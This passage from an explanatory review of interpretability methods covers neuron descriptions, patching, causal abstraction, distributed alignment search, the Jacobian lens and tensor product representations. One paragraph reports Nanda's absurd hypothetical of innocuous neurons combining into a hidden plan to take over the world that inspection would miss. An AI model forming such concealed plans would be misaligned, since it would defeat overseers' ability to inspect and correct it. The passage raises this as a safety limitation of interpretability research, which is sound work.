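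In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token in passages where the neuron was strongly active. Deleting a neuron makes the model's output worse, and substituting the judge's predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

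Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by the neuron's function in the network, judged from which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare function related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, and the researchers' descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations.

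They argue that the strongest activations also matter most. When they set the weakest 92.2% to zero, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models may therefore have more specialised neurons and still be harder to understand as a whole.

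The model Goodfire tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Another expert is always active, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai counted this expert too, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought the share needed down to 12%.

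### One word from two different contexts

A neuron that looks polysemantic because it responds to unrelated texts can still make the same, easily understood contribution to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" for both the writer of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John".

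At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons promoted two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons even when each one can be interpreted on its own.

Neurons are already useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

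### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

Even if every neuron in a model had exactly one meaning, a list of the active neurons at a given position wouldn't solve the binding problem, because neurons for "cats", "dogs" and "chase" don't show who is chasing whom. The "John" neuron has a similar limitation, because only the rest of the network's activity shows whether the text is about the Gospel or the program.

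Nanda applies the same concern to safety. Hindustan Times reports his deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neurons that each have a harmless description may still be harmful in combination. Because a single token needs hundreds of thousands of neurons, researchers could not check every combination.

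Some procedures also depend on parts of the model that have no MLP neurons. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku checks whether a line of text is nearly full, attention heads compare the character count with the line width. Describing a neuron that responded only to counts around 40 would be easy, but it would not reveal this comparison. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he calls MLPs fairly tractable already but favours other methods for attention and for the vectors passed between layers.

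Cammarata argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part, because each neuron researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. This could help researchers find bindings and procedures, but they would still have to describe the connections as well as the neurons. If swapping one word in a sentence changes every number in the network's vector for that sentence, a list of what each unit means would not be enough to show which word fills which role.

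## Testing use by changing internal states

A network's state can contain information that doesn't affect its output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. The network takes a number x, sets its three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. A probe can read x from either the first or the third unit, and both predict the output perfectly, but the first has no connection to the output. Recorded activations can't reveal this because the two units always hold the same value. Setting each of the two separately to a new value does reveal it, because only the change to the third affects the output.

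A researcher could just inspect the weights of such a small network, but in a language model, a state affects the output through many layers of further computation, so researchers usually change the state and see how the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes part of a state. The researcher sets a unit to zero or to its average value, or deletes the part of an activation vector h that lies along a direction v of length one, which leaves h − (v · h)v. If the network then does worse, it needed something in the removed part, but the drop does not show what. A model might fail a geography question because it lost a fact about France or because it could no longer parse the question. If performance does not drop, the network may still have been using the removed part, because other components sometimes compensate for a deleted one.

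Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the state h, which becomes h + αv. If adding a supposed "France" direction makes a model talk about France, the direction can influence the output in the expected way. But the researcher chooses the strength α, and the network might never produce the resulting state itself. In the small network, the second unit is 0 on every real input, yet adding 1 to it raises the output by 2, so steering would make an unused unit look important.

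Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value from another run of the same network. In Makelov and colleagues' example, a researcher runs a model on the source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark or its location. This method is more precise than the other two because the researcher can predict a particular answer, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

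### Causal abstraction

Patching can also test a hypothesis about a whole procedure. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. This hypothesis is a high-level model with named variables. To test it, the researcher must also map these variables to parts of the network, for example S to a specific group of units.

Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 6. In the high-level model, replacing the base's S (1 + 2 = 3) with the source's S (4 + 5 = 9) gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher runs the network on the base input, copies in the activations of the chosen units from the source run, and checks whether the output is also 12. If those units held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they held the final total, it would be 15.

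The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree for every input and every such change. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x)),

where L is the network, H is the high-level model, I ← i sets some part I of the network to the value i, and τ translates the network's states and interventions into those of the high-level model. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the high-level model.

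Perfect agreement is rare, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the high-level model. Agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable, a point that *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes about abstractions in general. The map therefore has to assign each variable its own part of the network.

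### Distributed alignment search

Early studies assigned each variable to its own group of units and tried many groupings in turn. This fails if the network spreads two variables over the same units. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in activation space instead.

Suppose that a layer has two units and encodes a variable along (1, 1), so that the variable depends on the sum of the units. The base vector is (3, 1) and the source vector is (0, 2). With v = (1, 1)/√2, the swap is

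h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

The new vector has the source's value along (1, 1), since its units add up to 2, and the base's value along (1, −1), since its units still differ by 2. Swapping only the first unit would give (0, 1), whose units add up to 1, which matches neither run.

DAS learns which direction to swap. If a variable needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole space, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the vector back. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs after swaps match those of the high-level model. Some coordinates can remain unassigned, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a subspace for activity irrelevant to the behavior. In the original method, researchers had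 to use trial and error to find how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, replaced this search with a learned mask that sets how much of each coordinate to swap.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that receives four items, w, x, y and z, and decides whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). They proposed a high-level model that computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. DAS found subspaces for both equalities with 100% accuracy. They could not break these subspaces down into representations of the individual items. The network therefore seemed to encode whether two items were equal, regardless of what they were, much as a program stores the result of a comparison in a variable.

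Their second test used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS again reached 100%, this time for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this subspace did break down into two parts, one for each word's identity. Copying both words from the source also copies the relation between them, so the swap had the right effect even though the subspace did not encode the relation itself. Geiger and colleagues found this only by testing a more detailed hypothesis, so a perfect score may not show what a subspace represents.

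### Dormant pathways

Patching along a learned direction can also produce the right output by a route the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with their three-unit network, whose output is twice the second unit plus the third. For inputs 1 and 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second vector into the first along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the variable x would also give 5, but here the third unit, which normally determines the output, is still 1.

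The direction combines two units that would each have no effect alone. The first differs between the runs but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 in both runs. Changing the values along the combined direction uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which then affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit's route to the output a dormant pathway.

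Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Replacing the signal with the one from a sentence that begins "Then, John and Mary" should make the model favour "John". Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP and another in the vector that layer 8 passes on. The earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's average preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference is gone and more than 100% means it has reversed.

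| What was replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole vector passed on by layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing one direction within the MLP substantially harmed the model, even though replacing everything in the MLP slightly helped it. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Such parts are easy to find because the MLP has 3,072 hidden units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. When they ran the corresponding test on a direction in the vector passed on by layer 8, most of the effect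 remained, and they accept that direction as a faithful representation of the signal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network gives the objection some support, because rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the distinction depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

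Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general account of these cases in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. In the small network, patching the whole state from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. Patching only along (1, 1, 0) raises it by 4, patching only the third unit also raises it by 4, and patching only along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, so the three effects add up to 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state changes the output in the opposite direction.

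DAS often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, it typically scores two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the effect grows, so training favours directions whose influence the rest of the state would normally offset. For a sentiment task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

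They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state next to every learned result. This would have exposed the problem in GPT-2's MLP, where patching the whole state had almost no effect, but not the one in the three-unit network, where patching the misleading direction has the same effect as patching the whole state. That case needs Makelov and colleagues' other test, which removes the disconnected part of the direction and checks whether the effect remains.

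### How flexible the map may be

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map between the network's states and the high-level variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with almost any network that performs the task.

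The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must give different inputs different activation vectors, and some activation vector at each layer must lead to each possible output. The network must solve the task and have enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm. Under these conditions, an activation vector identifies the input it came from. A flexible enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and produce an activation vector that makes the network output the same thing. The map, rather than the network, then carries out the algorithm. In the addition example, the test would indicate with one such map that the network computes x + y first, and with another that it computes x + z first.

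The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They used sentences like the ones about Mary and John, and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable was the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with small trained models that fail at the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on a fully trained model.

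The contrast is a reason to restrict DAS to linear maps, since a high score then depends on what the network has learned. This restriction relies on the assumption that networks encode variables linearly, which Sutter and colleagues regard as an open question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly. Curves such as the one for character counts are not clear counterexamples, because a linear map can still swap the whole subspace containing the curve.

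Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the proposed variable. More expressive maps made false pathways more likely, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But finding such a combination doesn't rule out the real variable, which the network might encode nonlinearly.

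Researchers can guard against these problems by choosing the type of map in advance and running the same search on a network with random weights. They can also test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. For addition, they might fit it on numbers below 50 and test it on larger ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, since the map it constructs is extremely overfitted. But their learned maps did well on held-out examples similar to the training data, so an ordinary test set is not enough.

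### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can also avoid fitting a direction to the desired answer by deriving it from the model's general behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, their Jacobian lens finds the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later.

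A small change to an activation vector in the middle of the model changes the final vectors at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that records how strongly each number in the first vector affects each number in the others. The lens averages it over many positions and a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction per token.

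Averaging over many texts matters because a concept's effect in a single text also depends on how that text uses it. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the model's "spider" activity makes it more likely to say "8". Averaged across many texts, the remaining effect is a tendency to say "spider". To read an activation vector, the researchers apply the same matrices to it and list the tokens with the highest scores.

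Researchers can replace one concept with another by writing part of a vector as a combination of the two concepts' directions and swapping the coefficients. If the vector contains 5 times the "France" direction and 1 times the "China" direction, the swap leaves it with 1 times "France" and 5 times "China". The part of the vector at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues made this swap in prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". The same edit worked for all four, so these computations seem to use a shared representation of the country. This is direct evidence for reuse across contexts, one of the properties of classical symbols.

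The example is more successful than most. The researchers ran 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, and the new answer became the model's first choice in 76 of them. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best with countries and worst with number words. Swaps failed most often when the original concept's direction was only weakly present in the vector, so the model may have represented those concepts in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

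The lens also finds intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed its answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps succeeded 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer, and that the swaps don't work merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

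### What depends on these directions

The researchers call the combinations of a few lens directions the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations, so they tested whether changing the rest could also change the model's answers. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. Swapping only the part of that representation inside the J-space changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger part outside it changed the answer 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space activity at its original level.

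A model can represent the same information during several tasks but use it in only some of them. When a model was given a passage in Spanish, the lens found "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal states made it name the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answer Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Continuing the text must therefore depend on some other representation of the language.

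Gurnee and colleagues found the same split with line lengths. When they replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, the model's reported line length changed from 46 to 65 characters, but the model still broke lines at the same place. From the reported length alone, a researcher would have concluded that these directions hold the model's character count, and from the line breaks alone, that they do nothing.

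They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by deleting the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They exempted tokens that the model was already likely to say next, so that the deletion would not simply block its answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and the model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Performance on mathematical problems dropped less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

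The researchers compare the J-space to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The deletion results fit the comparison, but the model often got worse at the harder tasks, which almost any damage might affect more. The swaps in the Spanish passage are stronger evidence, because every task required the same information and only some of the model's answers changed.

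The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several words to express. It also produces an unstructured list, which doesn't solve the binding problem any more than a list of active neurons would. Exchanging "cats" for "dogs" throughout a vector would not show how the model distinguishes the chaser from the chased. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model binds concepts in ways the lens can't detect. To test this, researchers need to change what fills one role without changing what fills the others.

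## Rebuilding activations from fillers and roles

In 1990, Smolensky described the tensor product representation, a code in which a single vector encodes which word fills which role. He proposed it for designing networks that store sentences and other structures. He also expected that if networks learned to represent language on their own, explaining them would require this kind of analysis. Researchers now test that idea by rebuilding a trained network's activations from fillers and roles and checking whether the network still behaves as before.

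### Multiplying fillers by roles

Adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total in any order. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each filler's vector f by a vector r for its role before adding. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a matrix (a table of numbers) whose entry in row i and column j is f_i × r_j.

Suppose the fillers are cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so this example leaves it out. With each inner bracket standing for one row, "cats chase dogs" becomes

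cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, −1]] = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

and "dogs chase cats" becomes

dogs ⊗ subject + cats ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [1, 1]] + [[1, −1], [0, 0]] = [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

The first column of both matrices is (1, 1), the sum of the two words. The second column is the subject minus the object. It is (1, −1) for the first sentence and (−1, 1) for the second, so it records who is chasing whom.

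A network can find the subject by multiplying the matrix by subject/2 = (½, ½). For the first sentence this gives (1, 0), which is "cats". Multiplying by object/2 gives (0, 1), which is "dogs". This step, called unbinding, works here because the dot product of the subject vector with itself is 2 and its dot product with the object vector is 0. In general, each role needs an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so adding a verb role would require role vectors with at least three numbers.

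Hinton and colleagues' separate groups of units for agents and patients are a special case. If subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the first column of the matrix holds the subject and the second holds the object. With the role vectors in the example, both words contribute to both columns. Weighted sums of the units can still recover the subject, although no single unit holds it.

The formula uses the same vector for "cats" whether it is the subject or the object. A code with unrelated features for "cats-as-subject" and "cats-as-object" needs 160 vectors for 80 nouns in two roles, while the formula needs 80 filler vectors and two role vectors.

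### Fitting the formula to a trained network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether ordinary networks develop this code without anyone building it in. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates a network's activation vector h by

ĥ = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where W turns the matrix of products into a vector of the right length and b is a constant vector.

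The researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to each element of an input. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring ĥ as close as possible to h, without changing the network. Finally, they take new inputs, replace h with ĥ, and count how often the rest of the network still produces the correct output.

W can also stretch and rotate the code. A network might use the code from the example but arrange it differently across its units. The information would be the same, just as a height is the same in feet or metres.

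DISCOVER works in the opposite direction from a probe. It starts from a list of fillers and roles and has to produce a vector containing everything that the rest of the network needs. The formula is also quite restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, changing the first letter of a list from Q to V must always add the same vector, so that

h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S) = h(V M Z).

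Nothing in the design of an ordinary network forces its activations to obey this equation.

McCoy, Smolensky, Tal Linzen and Ewan Dunbar introduced the method in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), applying it to recurrent networks and to models that turn sentences into vectors. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues developed a version that learns the roles itself and used it on a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a task of translating short commands into action sequences. When they edited the network's hidden states according to the structure they found, its output changed as predicted.

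### Lists of letters

In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so "Q M Z V R" becomes "Q R M V Z". In all three tasks, the correct output depends on which letters are in the list and where they are. They trained ten networks for each combination of task and design, using four designs: a multilayer perceptron, a recurrent network, a standard transformer, and a transformer whose output stage received only the vector at the first position. The last design forces the transformer to encode the whole list in one vector. A standard transformer can keep a separate vector for each letter, so it is an easier case for the formula.

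They compared several role schemes. In the list "Q M Z C", M's role could be second from the left, third from the right, or between Q and Z. A two-way scheme combines the left and right positions into one role. As a control, a bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, which removes all information about order.

The networks usually gave the right answer when they received vectors fitted with two-way positions in place of their own. The lowest average accuracy was 0.973, for the restricted transformers that reversed lists, and the other 11 combinations averaged above 0.99. The word-bag control did poorly on all three tasks. It worked much better for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

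Schemes with more parameters did not always fit better. The scheme based on neighbouring letters has 729 possible roles, compared with 21 for two-way positions, but it fitted less well. The schemes that count from only one end have equally many roles, but counting from the left generally fitted better for copying, and counting from the right for reversing.

Two-way positions include both ways of counting, so they can fit a network that uses only one. A successful fit shows that the formula captures the information the network's later stages need, but the formula may also include distinctions that the network does not make. To find the network's actual scheme, researchers would have to remove parts of the formula until removing any more reduced its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to know whether any code of this type would fit.

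### Sentences stored at a full stop

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, but the vector at the final full stop can draw on every word before it. McCoy and colleagues therefore examined this vector in Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They trained a separate decoder, a small transformer, to reproduce the preceding text from the vector. They then gave the decoder fitted vectors that it had not seen in training.

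The decoder correctly reproduced every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", from both the real vectors and vectors fitted with only three roles (subject, verb and object). For lists of three to five nouns, vectors fitted with two-way positions worked about as well as the real ones. A scheme that used the preceding noun as each noun's role did substantially worse, even though it had 301 roles instead of 12.

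The more complex sentences had relative clauses, passives, or two clauses joined together, so a word's grammatical role no longer determined its position. For these sentences, two-way positions fitted the activations much better than grammatical roles. This held even when the researchers trained decoders to produce a parse tree instead of the sentence. At full stops, these models seem to store mainly a sequence of words, though they may represent more grammar elsewhere.

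The decoder also did better on many of the fitted vectors than on the real ones. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reproduced 71% of the complex sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the fitted ones, although it was trained only on real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the filler-role code, that the decoder learned to rely on this code, and that the formula produces a cleaner version. They take this as evidence that networks are approximately, but not exactly, symbolic.

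Unlike the language model, the formula receives the correct words and positions for each sentence, so it can restore a word that has become hard to read in the real vector. The higher score is therefore good evidence about the code the decoder learned to read, but it does not show that each real vector contains the complete sentence.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

A separate decoder may rely on information that the language model never uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a second set of experiments in which GPT-OSS, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, had to use the fitted vectors itself. The six tasks were solving arithmetic problems such as "7 + -6 * 3", syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in three ways: from active to passive, from past to present tense, and from statement to question.

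The researchers replaced the model's vectors at every layer, for every token from the first one that differed between prompts for the same task. The most successful scheme treated each token's vector as a sum of contributions from that token and all earlier ones. Each role combined the earlier token's position with the current token's. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "helped" includes "spy" in a role that combines the positions of the subject noun and the verb. This lets the same word contribute differently at different places in the sentence.

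With this scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector represented only its own token did worse, which suggests that the model combines several tokens in one vector. Using word positions alone as roles came fairly close on the language tasks, but roles based on task structure were better on all six.

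The researchers wrote a program for each task that assigned those roles. These programs did much of the analysis, such as working out which noun was the subject or which list belonged to the variable x. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-OSS can use vectors organised in this way, but not how it derives that organisation from the text.

The formula also limits what the vectors can contain, because each term depends on one token and its role, not on the values of two numbers together. In the arithmetic task, the fitted vectors give GPT-OSS the parts of the problem, and the model probably does the multiplication while generating the answer.

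### Changing one filler or one role

If a vector is a sum of separate products, an experimenter can change one part of a sentence by subtracting one product and adding another. To replace the subject "cats" with "dogs", the edit is

h_new = h − W(cats ⊗ subject) + W(dogs ⊗ subject).

This may change every number in h, but it should leave the object unchanged. An experimenter can also keep the filler and change the role, which moves the word to another place in the sentence.

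McCoy and colleagues edited the networks' real vectors in this way and used the fitted formula to calculate what to subtract and add. The edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks that stored a list in one vector. At full stops in the seven language models, they worked nearly as well as the decoder's accuracy allowed.

For GPT-OSS, the researchers tested 31 types of edit across the six tasks. An edit counted as successful if the model answered as though it had received the changed input, and the average success rate was 0.903. The examples that they describe in most detail include:

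| Edit | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one number | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 97.8% |
| Change which function the program calls | Python | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Python | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Present tense | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Present tense | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Present tense | 95.8% |

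In the adjective example, the original sentence was "The economists stopped the polite tourists". After the edit, GPT-OSS treated the economists as the polite ones. Moving a relative clause is harder, because it involves several words and can require the model to change a verb from singular to plural. Most of the rates in the table are above the average for all 31 types, so some of the other edits must have worked less well.

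Each edit changed the vectors of all the tokens that, according to the formula, should contain the word. When the researchers changed only the word's own vector, replacing a filler worked almost as well, but moving a word succeeded much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word and to spread information about its place in the structure over later tokens.

These edits could have worked by changing word order rather than grammatical structure. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" so that it describes the librarian takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. But in the first sentence it moves from a phrase describing the subject into the object, while in the second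 it moves from the object into a phrase describing the object. If the edits changed only word order, the vector calculated for one sentence should also work in the other.

The edits succeeded 94–100% of the time in the sentences they were meant for. In the mismatched sentences, they succeeded at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 conditions and 38–61% of the time in the other four, all of which involved relative clauses. The edits' success therefore depends on grammatical structure, though perhaps not on structure alone.

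Unlike distributed alignment search, DISCOVER has no incentive to exploit dormant pathways, because its training only rewards it for reproducing the network's activations.

### Combinations missing from the fit

Successful edits do not prove that a network combines reusable fillers and roles, because DISCOVER can learn a separate vector for each filler-role pair. Suppose every filler vector and every role vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Each filler-role product then has a single 1, in a different position for each pair, so W can map each pair to an unrelated vector. The formula would then be equivalent to a list of separate features such as "cats-as-subject".

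McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some filler-role pairs out of DISCOVER's training. For example, the training lists might include A in many positions but never in first place. DISCOVER can infer the missing pair from the others if the network has one vector for A and one for first place and combines them in a regular way, but not if the network has an unrelated vector for every pair.

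They compared the results with the best score possible without such regularity. For a list of six letters with three pairs not seen by DISCOVER, an ideal guesser would place the letters from the other three pairs correctly and distribute the rest at random over the remaining places. Only one of the 3! = 6 possible arrangements is correct, so the guesser succeeds one time in six. For n unseen pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. With one unseen pair, only one place is left and the baseline is 100%, so the test is informative only with two or more.

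With more unseen pairs, DISCOVER clearly beat the baseline for all seven language models, for GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks, and for every letter network except the standard transformer that interleaved lists. In some of the language models, however, DISCOVER did no better than the baseline on the first layer.

GPT-OSS's other exception was arithmetic. In a preliminary test with two unseen pairs, DISCOVER got 43% right, below the 50% baseline. One possible reason is that there are few digits to begin with and the researchers left out three from each position, so DISCOVER had few examples from which to learn what the digits in that position have in common. Another is that GPT-OSS represents numbers differently in different positions. Either way, the high success rate of the arithmetic edits does not show that GPT-OSS uses the same vector for a number wherever it occurs.

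The test often required training DISCOVER with an added penalty that pushes entire dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero. Having fewer dimensions makes it harder for DISCOVER to give each pair its own vector. In preliminary tests on three of the language models, DISCOVER got none of the unseen combinations right without the penalty and 86–90% right with it. The result therefore depends on how researchers fit the formula, but the penalty can't create regularity that isn't there. McCoy and colleagues built artificial systems to check this, and DISCOVER failed on unseen pairs in those with unrelated vectors for each pair but succeeded in those with regular binding.

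The missing pairs were new to DISCOVER but not necessarily to the network, so the result is not direct evidence about whether a network can handle combinations missing from its own training. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network might learn regular codes for the combinations in its training data without learning to produce codes for new ones.

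### Squares and colours in Othello-GPT

The formula can also serve as a probe. In Othello-GPT, the transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, ordinary linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three states ("mine", "yours" and empty). Nothing in the probes connects the direction for "mine" on one square with the direction for "mine" on another.

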